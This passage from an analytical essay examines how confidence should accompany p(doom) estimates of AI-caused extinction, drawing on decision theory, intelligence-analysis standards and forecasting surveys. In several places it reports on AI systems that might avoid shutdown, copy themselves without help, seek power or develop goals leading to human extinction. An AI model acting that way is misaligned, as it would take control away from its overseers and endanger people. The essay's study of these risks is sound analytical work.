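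People's probability estimates were also clearly related to their confidence. In the supplement's full results, an estimate of 0 or 100 percent went with a rating about one point higher on the five-point scale for reliable evidence than an estimate of 50 percent, with the other answers held constant. People who were surer of the outcome also thought they had better evidence, which is consistent with either good reasoning or self-deception.

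### The argument that a probability already includes confidence

Many decision theorists think that confidence shouldn't affect a choice once the probability is right. In the standard theory, a person compares actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Confidence in the probability isn't part of this calculation. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this about expected utility, but they defend taking reliability into account, mainly on ethical grounds, because many people think a government shouldn't harm anyone without concrete evidence.

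The argument starts from the possibility that several models of the world could be correct. "Model" here means a hypothesis about how things work, not an AI system, so "hypothesis" is the safer word. If exactly one hypothesis on a list is correct, and each implies some probability for an event, then the overall probability of the event is

P(event) = P(H₁) × P(event if H₁) + P(H₂) × P(event if H₂) + …

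This is the average of the probabilities that the hypotheses imply, weighted by how likely each hypothesis is to be correct. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, another paper from the 1987 workshop, defends the rule by pointing out that anyone who breaks it can be led to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster's hypotheses about a flood average out to 10 percent, but the forecaster announces 15. The forecaster should then be willing to buy a ticket that pays $100 if the flood happens for $15, based on the announced figure, and to sell an identical ticket for $10, based on the hypotheses. Anyone who takes both offers gains $5 from the forecaster whether or not the flood happens.

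Once the forecaster has averaged correctly over the hypotheses, a confidence level seems to add nothing. The average already reflects doubts about which hypothesis is correct, so lowering it for low confidence would count those doubts twice. Kyburg concludes that probabilities of probabilities contribute nothing conceptually, because a single joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of hypothesis and outcome, can hold all the information.

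Pearl goes further and says that people don't even need a separate distribution over probabilities. His example is a coin from an unscrupulous gambler. There is an 80 percent chance that the coin is fair, a 10 percent chance that it lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. The average chance of heads is 50 percent, the same as for an ordinary coin. The model used to calculate that average also shows how much the estimate would move if the gambler confessed, so it provides both the probability and the confidence.

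This argument is convincing about what a forecaster needs to have in mind, but readers of published estimates get only the average. Kyburg himself notes that many joint distributions can produce the same averages, so looking only at the averages can lose information. The argument also assumes that the forecaster can list the hypotheses and weight each one, and people who distrust estimates of extinction often doubt that anyone can do this.

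### What the average hides

Consider two forecasters who both put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent.

In case A, the forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a pessimistic hypothesis is correct. If it is, the risk is 50 percent, and otherwise it is zero. The average is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0, or 10 percent. In case B, the forecaster also has several hypotheses, but each implies a risk of 10 percent, so the average is 10 percent however likely each hypothesis is.

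Now suppose researchers run a test that bears on whether the pessimistic hypothesis is correct. If it is, there is an 80 percent chance of a worrying result. If it isn't, the chance of a worrying result is only 20 percent. A worrying result is therefore four times likelier under the pessimistic hypothesis, and a reassuring result is four times likelier if that hypothesis is wrong. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, a worrying result in case A raises the chance that the pessimistic hypothesis is correct to

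(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50 percent.

Half of 50 percent is 25 percent, so the estimated probability of extinction rises from 10 to 25 percent. After a reassuring result, the chance that the pessimistic hypothesis is correct falls to 0.04 / 0.68, or about 6 percent, and the estimated probability of extinction falls to about 3 percent.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10% |
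| After a worrying result | 25% | 10% |
| After a reassuring result | about 3% | 10% |

The forecaster in case B may learn which hypothesis is correct, but all the hypotheses imply the same risk, so the estimate stays at 10 percent. Someone who heard only "10 percent" from each forecaster could not have predicted this difference.

The forecaster in case A expects further research to move the estimate, but can't expect a rise on average, because anyone who expected that should already have raised their estimate. There is a 32 percent chance of a worrying result, which would raise the estimate to 25 percent, and a 68 percent chance of a reassuring one, which would lower it to 2.94 percent. The weighted average is 0.32 × 25 + 0.68 × 2.94 ≈ 10 percent, the same as the current estimate.

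The two cases also differ when the same hypotheses apply to more than one event. Suppose the 10 percent is the chance that a new rocket fails, and the operator plans two launches. In case A, both rockets may share a design flaw, so the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent. In case B, the launches are independent, so the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. An insurer covering both rockets would want to know which case applied, even though the chance of any single launch failing is the same in both.

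The forecaster in case B doesn't necessarily have better evidence. The hypotheses might all imply 10 percent because careful work on each led to the same answer, or because the forecaster heard the figure somewhere and never thought about what could make it wrong. The test won't change the estimate in either case, so responsiveness can't be used as a measure of reliability.

The economist John Maynard Keynes drew a related distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He used "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence behind a conclusion. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always increases the weight. For example, one urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the evidence for that figure has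 more weight for the first.

Weight is closest to Friedman and Zeckhauser's reliability, since both concern how much evidence a judgment rests on. Keynes showed that more weight does not always narrow the spread of plausible answers. In Case A, for example, the standard deviation of the risk across the hypotheses, a common measure of spread, is 20 percentage points before the test and 25 after a worrying result. The forecaster has more evidence but is less sure how large the risk is, because the pessimistic hypothesis has gone from unlikely to as likely as not.

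Keynes was unsure how much weight should matter in practice. He found it plausible that people should take it into account when deciding what to do, but had trouble thinking of a clear example. He also warned that it is often impossible to tell which of two bodies of evidence is larger. This would make it hard to rank p(doom) estimates by weight, since one forecaster may have studied AI systems and another the history of technology.

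### Can an analyst be almost certain with low confidence?

The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 describes likelihood and confidence as "separate but not separable", because some likelihoods cannot sensibly be paired with some confidence levels. It illustrates this with two invented statements. The paper calls it plausible for analysts to judge that Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow and to have moderate confidence in that judgment. It calls it nonsensical for them to judge that Sylvania almost certainly will invade tomorrow while having low confidence in that judgment.

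The averaging rule helps to explain why the second statement sounds wrong. Suppose an analyst's reasoning implies a 97 percent chance of an invasion, but the analyst thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the reasoning is worthless. Without it, the analyst would fall back on the fact that countries rarely invade their neighbours on any given day, and would put the chance at, say, 1 percent. The overall probability is then

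⅔ × 97 + ⅓ × 1 ≈ 65 percent.

That is "likely" on the US scale, well below "almost certain". An analyst who has doubts this serious but still says "almost certainly" has failed to lower the probability to account for them.

But officials have used something very like the nonsensical combination. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount how Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President Bush in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden said it was of course part of a weapons programme, but he could say so only with low confidence because the CIA couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike, citing the low confidence. Hayden seems to have meant that he was sure, mostly because no other explanation made sense, but had little direct evidence. His statement is coherent if confidence means reliability in Friedman and Zeckhauser's sense. But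 if it means responsiveness, it's hard to see how someone could be almost certain of a conclusion and also expect new information to change it substantially.

Under the rule, an analyst whose estimate is 97 percent can give at most a 6 percent chance to the estimate later falling to 50 percent or below. If that chance were higher, the average of the possible future estimates would be less than 97 percent.

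In absolute terms, the same limit applies to small probabilities, because a 3 percent chance that Sylvania will invade is a 97 percent chance that it won't. A forecaster whose estimate is 10 percent can consistently give at most a 20 percent chance that the estimate will reach 50 percent or more. Case A is exactly at this limit, so it is about as unstable in this respect as a 10 percent estimate can be. A person who estimates 10 percent and says the figure could just as easily turn out to be 90 is contradicting themselves.

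However, small probabilities can move much more in proportion to their size. An estimate of 1 percent could rise tenfold or fall a hundredfold without breaking the rule, while an estimate of 97 percent can't rise by even a twentieth.

Low confidence also fits more naturally with a small probability if the event is rare to begin with. Suppose the analyst's reasoning had implied a 3 percent chance of an invasion, with the same one-in-three chance that the reasoning is worthless and the same fallback of 1 percent. The average is about 2.3 percent, which is still a remote chance, so the analyst can admit serious doubts and barely change the estimate. With a fallback of 50 percent, the same doubts would raise the estimate more than sixfold, to nearly 19 percent.

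How much low confidence should affect a small estimate depends on what the forecaster would believe if their reasoning failed. In *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence*, Levin (2025) interprets "very unlikely", which means 6 to 20 percent on the scale he uses, as 80 to 94 percent certainty that something else will happen. He thinks the analyst needs evidence or reasoning for that certainty, and that a lack of signs that the event will happen isn't enough. On this view, a 10 percent estimate of extinction is a fairly strong claim that humanity will survive, and someone who knows nothing about the subject isn't justified in making it.

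This is a useful corrective for people who treat 10 percent as a modest answer when they don't know, but it probably goes too far for events like invasions. Nobody needs to study Sylvania's army to think it won't attack tomorrow, because most countries don't attack on most days. People disagree about whether extinction from AI is similar. Someone who regards it as an extraordinary claim will fall back on a number near zero, while someone who thinks that creating a more capable species is dangerous by default will fall back on a much higher one. Both could report 10 percent with low confidence, but their doubts would lower the first person's estimate and raise the second's.

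Levin also proposes a way to keep likelihood and confidence separate. He would let the evidence and reasoning determine how certain the analyst is, and use confidence only to rate the work behind the judgment. His sample criteria, each scored from 0 to 4, include how many people took part, how much time they had and whether they examined alternatives. The dinner guest would score close to zero on everything. But a large team could earn a high score by spending months on a question and considering every alternative, even if it had hardly any evidence to study.

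### How well stated certainty matches accuracy

A confidence level is useful only if analysts have some idea of how good their judgments are. Friedman later tested whether they do with a much larger group in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials made 63,130 assessments at four military education institutions, each judging the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

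The study measures calibration, so "overconfident" here means that officials gave probabilities too close to 0 or 100 percent. They were not asked to rate how well founded their answers were. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Friedman also reports that officials were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they claimed complete certainty, and that those who expressed the most certainty tended to be the least accurate.

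He scored accuracy by squaring the gap between each probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered "50 percent" to everything would have scored 0.250, and the average official scored 0.280. The statements officials considered more probable were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but they lost the benefit of it by overstating their certainty.

Using words instead of numbers didn't solve the problem. In the part of the survey that used verbal terms, 32 percent of the statements that officials called "almost certain" were false. An outsider might therefore have good reason to put low confidence in an "almost certain" judgment, even if the analyst who made it would find that combination absurd.

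Friedman acknowledges that quick survey answers are a poor guide to finished intelligence reports. When David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, they found them underconfident rather than overconfident. Reviews of real US judgments have had mixed results. Careful analysis and the fear of public error may make analysts more cautious than they are in a survey. Some public estimates of extinction risk follow years of thought, but a p(doom) given on stage at an interviewer's request is probably closer to a survey answer.

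Overconfidence of this kind also seems fairly easy to reduce. Friedman gave a random group of officials an explanation, which took about two minutes to read, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who hadn't seen it (lower is better), and almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme probabilities.

The survey doesn't justify raising a 10 percent estimate of extinction to 32 percent. A large share of its statements were true, so officials who were too sure that a statement was false were often wrong. Extinction wasn't one of those statements, and nobody knows how often claims like it come true. Another of Friedman's results would be a reason to lower the estimate. He asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others how likely it was that Boko Haram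 had killed more than ISIS. Across 280 questions like this, the two average probabilities added up to 110 percent instead of about 100, which suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. If the same bias applies here, people will give a higher probability of extinction when asked for the chance that AI will kill everyone than their answers would imply if they were asked for the chance that it won't.

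## What the extinction estimates rest on

The three parts of confidence are how widely informed people disagree, how reliable their evidence is and how far new information would move them. Researchers can examine all three for extinction forecasts, even though nobody can score those forecasts the way Friedman scored the officials' answers. Most of the data comes from one organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, which has been asking experts and superforecasters about AI risk since 2022.

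### How far informed people disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 forecasters, a mix of subject experts and superforecasters, estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes, and could earn bonuses for persuading one another. The superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years, was about 2 percent, and the AI experts' was 12 percent. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and few people changed their minds.

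Some participants later blamed the format, complaining in comments below the announcement of hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week and teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42 percent of them, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to extinction risks.

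In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people and much more discussion. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes a collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Many of those who changed their estimates said the project's arguments were not the reason.

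The Forecasting Research Institute found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, though many people assume this question is the main dispute. They disagreed about when AI would be far beyond humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for such a system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

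These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group looked at what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans got there. Each side had a reference class of sorts, and there was no agreed way to decide which one applied.

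Much of the gap was about timing. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. A deadline of 2100 falls between those dates, so it makes the groups' views on AI's long-term effects look further apart than they are.

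The final estimates of 0.12 percent and 20 percent differ by a factor of about 167. This gap overstates how much experts in general disagree, because the institute chose people for their opposing views. But it shows that informed people can still disagree this much after weeks of discussion, without either side making an obvious mistake.

### The current figures

In its more recent surveys, the institute mostly asks about a catastrophe that falls well short of extinction. In May and June 2026, it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group it surveys repeatedly, for the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population (roughly 800 million people) within a five-year period. The panel also gave estimates for two scenarios described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still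 only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The median forecasts by four leading AI models, mentioned earlier, come from the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (*AIRO*), a project the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. Each model searches the web, reads the sources it chooses and submits a probability with a short rationale. The process runs every week, so the estimates can reflect recent events (*AIRO*, 2026).

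| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about 10% of people or more (not extinction) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no condition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecasts are higher than the median expert's, but they also vary. For 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a range from 1.5 percent, by Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5 percent, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These, too, are chances of a catastrophe on the 10 percent scale.

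These figures give only a rough upper limit on the probability of extinction. The 2022 tournament asked about both events, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was about 18 percent of their median for the lesser catastrophe. If the same ratio held for the 2026 experts, their 5 percent by 2100 would imply about 0.9 percent for extinction. This calculation is crude because the two groups are different people and there is no reason to expect the same ratio from both. Someone whose main worry is a superintelligence that no longer needs humans would put the ratio much closer to one, because an AI that could kill a tenth of humanity despite human resistance might well be able to kill everyone.

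The experts and superforecasters agree much more about smaller disasters. Experts put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 percent, and superforecasters put it at 70 percent. In explaining their forecasts for the larger catastrophe, some forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before 10 percent of the population died. People seem to disagree more about how far a disaster would spread than about whether one will happen.

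Estimates from other surveys vary widely, depending on who answers. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. Their median was 5 percent, but Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, points out that the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at a Harvard event that adapted the same question. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

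A survey of AI researchers can be skewed in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. There is no neutral group to ask, because nearly everyone who knows a lot about advanced AI has chosen to work on building it or preventing its dangers.

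Individual estimates go higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 under business as usual. That survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so a headline about it could sound more alarming than Irving's estimate while describing an outcome thousands of times less deadly.

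Estimates also depend on the format of the question. When the institute surveyed the public for the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another. The second version asked for odds instead of a percentage and used different examples of unlikely events. An institute employee guessed that the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, because they had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a small fraction of the effect would be large compared with the differences people usually argue about.

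AI models' estimates vary much less than people's. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, without web access, and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks these answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, since the models were probably trained on much the same text, including published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The institute's four models can look up human estimates on the web, so a match between their estimates and the experts' wouldn't be independent confirmation either.

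### Arguments and observations

An estimate can be reliable even when people disagree about it, if it rests on good evidence rather than prior belief. Much of the case that AI could cause human extinction is an argument about systems that do not exist yet. Its main steps are the four points of disagreement in the 2023 collaboration: AI becomes far more capable than humans, it develops goals that would lead to extinction, it is able to kill everyone, and society fails to stop it.

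The estimate depends heavily on judgment. If each of the four steps has a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the chance of extinction by this route is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. With 30 percent at each step it is 0.8 percent, and with 70 percent it is 24 percent. Those last two results differ by a factor of about 30, yet few people could show from evidence that 70 percent is right and 30 percent is wrong for, say, the second step.

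The sceptics in the collaboration distrusted arguments with several steps, which is generally reasonable because long chains of reasoning about the future often fail at a step nobody was worried about. But survival can also be treated as the outcome that needs several steps. The concerned group began its summary of its own view by claiming that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival needs four things to go right, each with a 70 percent chance, the chance of extinction is 76 percent. A reader of the institute's post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position omitted the claim about survival, so the two sides may have understood each other slightly less well than the institute thought.

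Observations of present AI systems provide more evidence about some steps than others. They provide a great deal about how fast AI is becoming more capable. They provide some about the second step, because researchers can test whether a model tries to avoid being shut down or to copy itself to other computers, but results from today's models may not hold for much more capable ones. Hubinger relies on this possible difference when he calls the risk from present models low but worries about superintelligence. Almost no observations bear on whether an advanced AI could kill every human.

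Forecasters disagree about how to interpret early evidence of how society will respond to AI. In 2026, Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model. Some members of the expert panel took this as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to start restricting releases soon. Others argued that governments have less need to act when companies show such restraint. The panel's median forecast was a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models already on the market.

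Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that the people who have been good at predicting AI have a much worse record on those subjects. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of earlier predictions whose technical claims mostly held up but whose political and cultural claims mostly did not. If Nardo is right, the people who know most about the first step of the argument have no special authority on the last step.

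### Forecasters' records on AI progress

Some of the 2022 tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also covers three standard tests of AI models' knowledge, mathematics and reading, on which AI scored far higher than most participants expected. On average, the superforecasters had given the four results a 9.7 percent chance, and the experts 24.6 percent.

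These four surprises are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, since the same advances in language models probably caused all of them. But forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical questions with a $1 million reward. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but had given this only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

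AI forecasters did no better on this question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

These forecasters are not necessarily underestimating extinction as well. They don't underestimate all new technology: in the 2022 tournament, both groups were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. More importantly, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Extinction would be an effect on the world, and so far AI's effects on the world have lagged well behind its test scores.

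However, the record weakens one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates. Superforecasters are trusted because they have been accurate on other subjects, but their forecasts of AI progress have been further off than those of the experts, who gave higher estimates of risk.

### Whether accuracy carries over

The tournament results so far give little help in choosing whose extinction estimates to adopt. Using the 38 questions that had answers, the institute found essentially no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

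That rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. With so few questions, many of them of this kind, a forecaster's score is a noisy measure of skill, and the noise could hide a real connection between skill and views on extinction. The result is therefore a reason not to defer to either group, but it doesn't show that skill is useless.

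Reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe from AI would be only weak evidence for the sceptics' lower estimate of the risk. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration gave this outcome a 99.88 percent chance, and the concerned group gave it 80 percent. By Bayes' rule, survival would favour the sceptics' estimate by a factor of 99.88/80, or about 1.25. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally credible would then give the sceptics' estimate only a 56 percent chance of having been the better one. People can learn much more from the intermediate forecasts, such as how capable AI will be in 2030, but only if they also agree on how those results bear on extinction.

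AI forecasters have the same difficulty and some of their own. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and public data. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute had already acknowledged the problem and planned a new round with human forecasters. Since then, as Alexander notes, AI has also equalled or beaten top humans in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, so AI's skill on ordinary questions is no longer in much doubt.

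Nearly every estimate of extinction depends on conditional judgments, such as how dangerous superintelligence would be if someone built it. Alexander describes a test by the institute, about a year earlier, in which AI models did significantly worse when they had to forecast what would happen if something else happened first. Today's models are probably better at this, but the experts Alexander spoke to still thought they were behind top superforecasters. The institute is now studying these questions with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. This should show whether AI can reason about causes in a game, but not whether it can do so for human extinction.

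### What would move the estimates

The 2023 collaboration looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theory, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group.

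On average, though, the institute expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. A small average can still include a large change in an unlikely case. But a forecaster can't consistently expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, which limits how likely a sceptic can think a large rise is. Someone at 0.12 percent can consistently give at most a 1.2 percent chance to ever reaching 10 percent, while a concerned participant at 20 percent could give as much as an 81 percent chance to eventually falling to 1 percent or lower.

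The two groups also wanted different information. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about research on making AI systems follow human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Faster progress in AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group. This may explain why forecasters did not obviously change their minds about extinction after being so wrong about mathematics.

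The 2026 panel's scenarios suggest that the pace of progress matters somewhat more to its experts. Their median probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people by 2100 was 5 percent overall, 10 percent if progress by 2030 is rapid, and 2 percent if it is slow. Learning which scenario is correct could therefore double the estimate or more than halve it within a few years. These are again not estimates of extinction, and the experts may not revise their views as their hypothetical answers imply when the evidence arrives.

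It is hard to tell whether recent findings have changed the estimates. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 fell from 12 percent in 2022 to 5 percent in 2026, even though AI advanced faster in that period than almost anyone had predicted. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different experts, and the earlier group had unusually strong links to effective altruism, so the fall is not evidence that anyone became less worried.

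Asking the same people twice is more informative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panel members again answered a question about how important AI will be to society. 74 percent stayed within one point of their first answer, but many changed their view of the most likely outcome. The share of experts who thought AI would probably be the "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. However, the question was about AI's importance, and someone can come to think AI more important without thinking it more likely to kill everyone.

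Some individuals report becoming more worried. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). "Now" implies that his view changed, but the size of the change is unknown without an earlier and a later number. Kauk found that newer AI models did not give higher estimates than older ones, and that letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate but raised the upper end of the range it gave as plausible.

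### Grading the three parts

Judged by the range of reasonable opinion, the published estimates of extinction by 2100 deserve low confidence. Well-informed people who have heard the other side's arguments still give answers that differ by a factor of more than 100. Some of those answers may be unreasonable, which would make the true range narrower, but it is hard to decide whom to exclude. The superforecasters have the best general record but underestimated AI progress the most, while many of the experts who did better on AI chose their field because they were already worried about it.

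The reliability of the evidence also rates low for extinction by 2100, because the later steps of the argument rest almost entirely on judgment. For a deadline such as 2030, a grader could reasonably choose moderate. Systems in 2030 will probably be closer to ones researchers can already test, and forecasters who differ widely about the century mostly give low probabilities for the next few years. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly before 2030 would disagree, because the systems that matter would then be nothing like today's. A grader who is convinced by the comparison with earlier extinctions of less intelligent species might choose moderate even for 2100, because the concerned group's estimate would then have some historical support.

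Responsiveness is the hardest part to grade, but moderate seems about right. An estimate's being unlikely to change counts in favour of confidence, because a government would gain little by waiting. The 2023 participants found no single question that was likely to bring their views much closer together by 2030, yet the 2026 experts' answers suggest that a few years of evidence about the pace of AI could change an estimate by a factor of two or more. A grader should choose low if they think tests of more advanced systems will soon show whether those systems can be controlled. They could choose high if they expect the tests to be as open to interpretation as Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, but that grade would mean only that the estimates are unlikely to change, however poor they are.

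## Rewriting a 10 percent estimate as an intelligence judgment

On 9 September 2026, the day after Evan Hubinger's post, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton whether AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026), he said 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The first remark is about likelihood and the second is about confidence, so together they form a rough intelligence judgment.

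Hinton's two remarks, that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate and that 10 percent is a reasonable one, can sound contradictory. He can probably make both because it is easier to reject bad estimates than to find the right one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *“AI教父”辛顿* that Hinton also called it foolish to put the chance at only 1 percent. But his reason for doubting such estimates, that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are, does little to rule out 1 percent. A sceptic could accept that there is no precedent and still start from a very low number.

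Hinton has sometimes declined to give a number. In an interview transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, he joked that the chance was between zero and 100 percent, and would say only that extinction was "not inconceivable". That is close to what Sherman Kent meant by "possible", which he used when the evidence supports no odds. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton on another occasion gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years and called such numbers "all just gut feelings".

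US analysts have to explain how a major judgment differs from their earlier ones, and Hinton's figures show why readers need this explanation. If the risk is the same every year, a 20 percent chance over 20 years means a chance of 1 − 0.8^(10/20), or about 10.6 percent, over ten years. His two estimates therefore match almost exactly if "catastrophic harm" and extinction are the same event, which they may not be. But he also told the BBC that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or fewer. A shorter timeline should have raised his ten-year estimate, unless something else lowered it.

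### Filling in what the number omits

Suppose a researcher says only, "My p(doom) is 10 percent." Nobody else can turn this into a complete judgment, because only the researcher knows the missing details. The details used here are one invented example.

The researcher means the death of every human, caused by AI systems that no person or government controls. This excludes extinction caused by a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, so someone who counts deliberate misuse should give a higher number. The estimate is for extinction by 31 December 2036 and is unconditional.

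The judgment also needs to specify what has to happen by the deadline. If an AI system took control in 2035 and killed everyone in 2040, the researcher's forecast would count humanity as having survived to 2036, although it might already have been too late to prevent the deaths. A government may care more about the last date on which it could act. The chance that extinction becomes unavoidable by 2036 is at least as high as the chance that it happens by then, and could be much higher.

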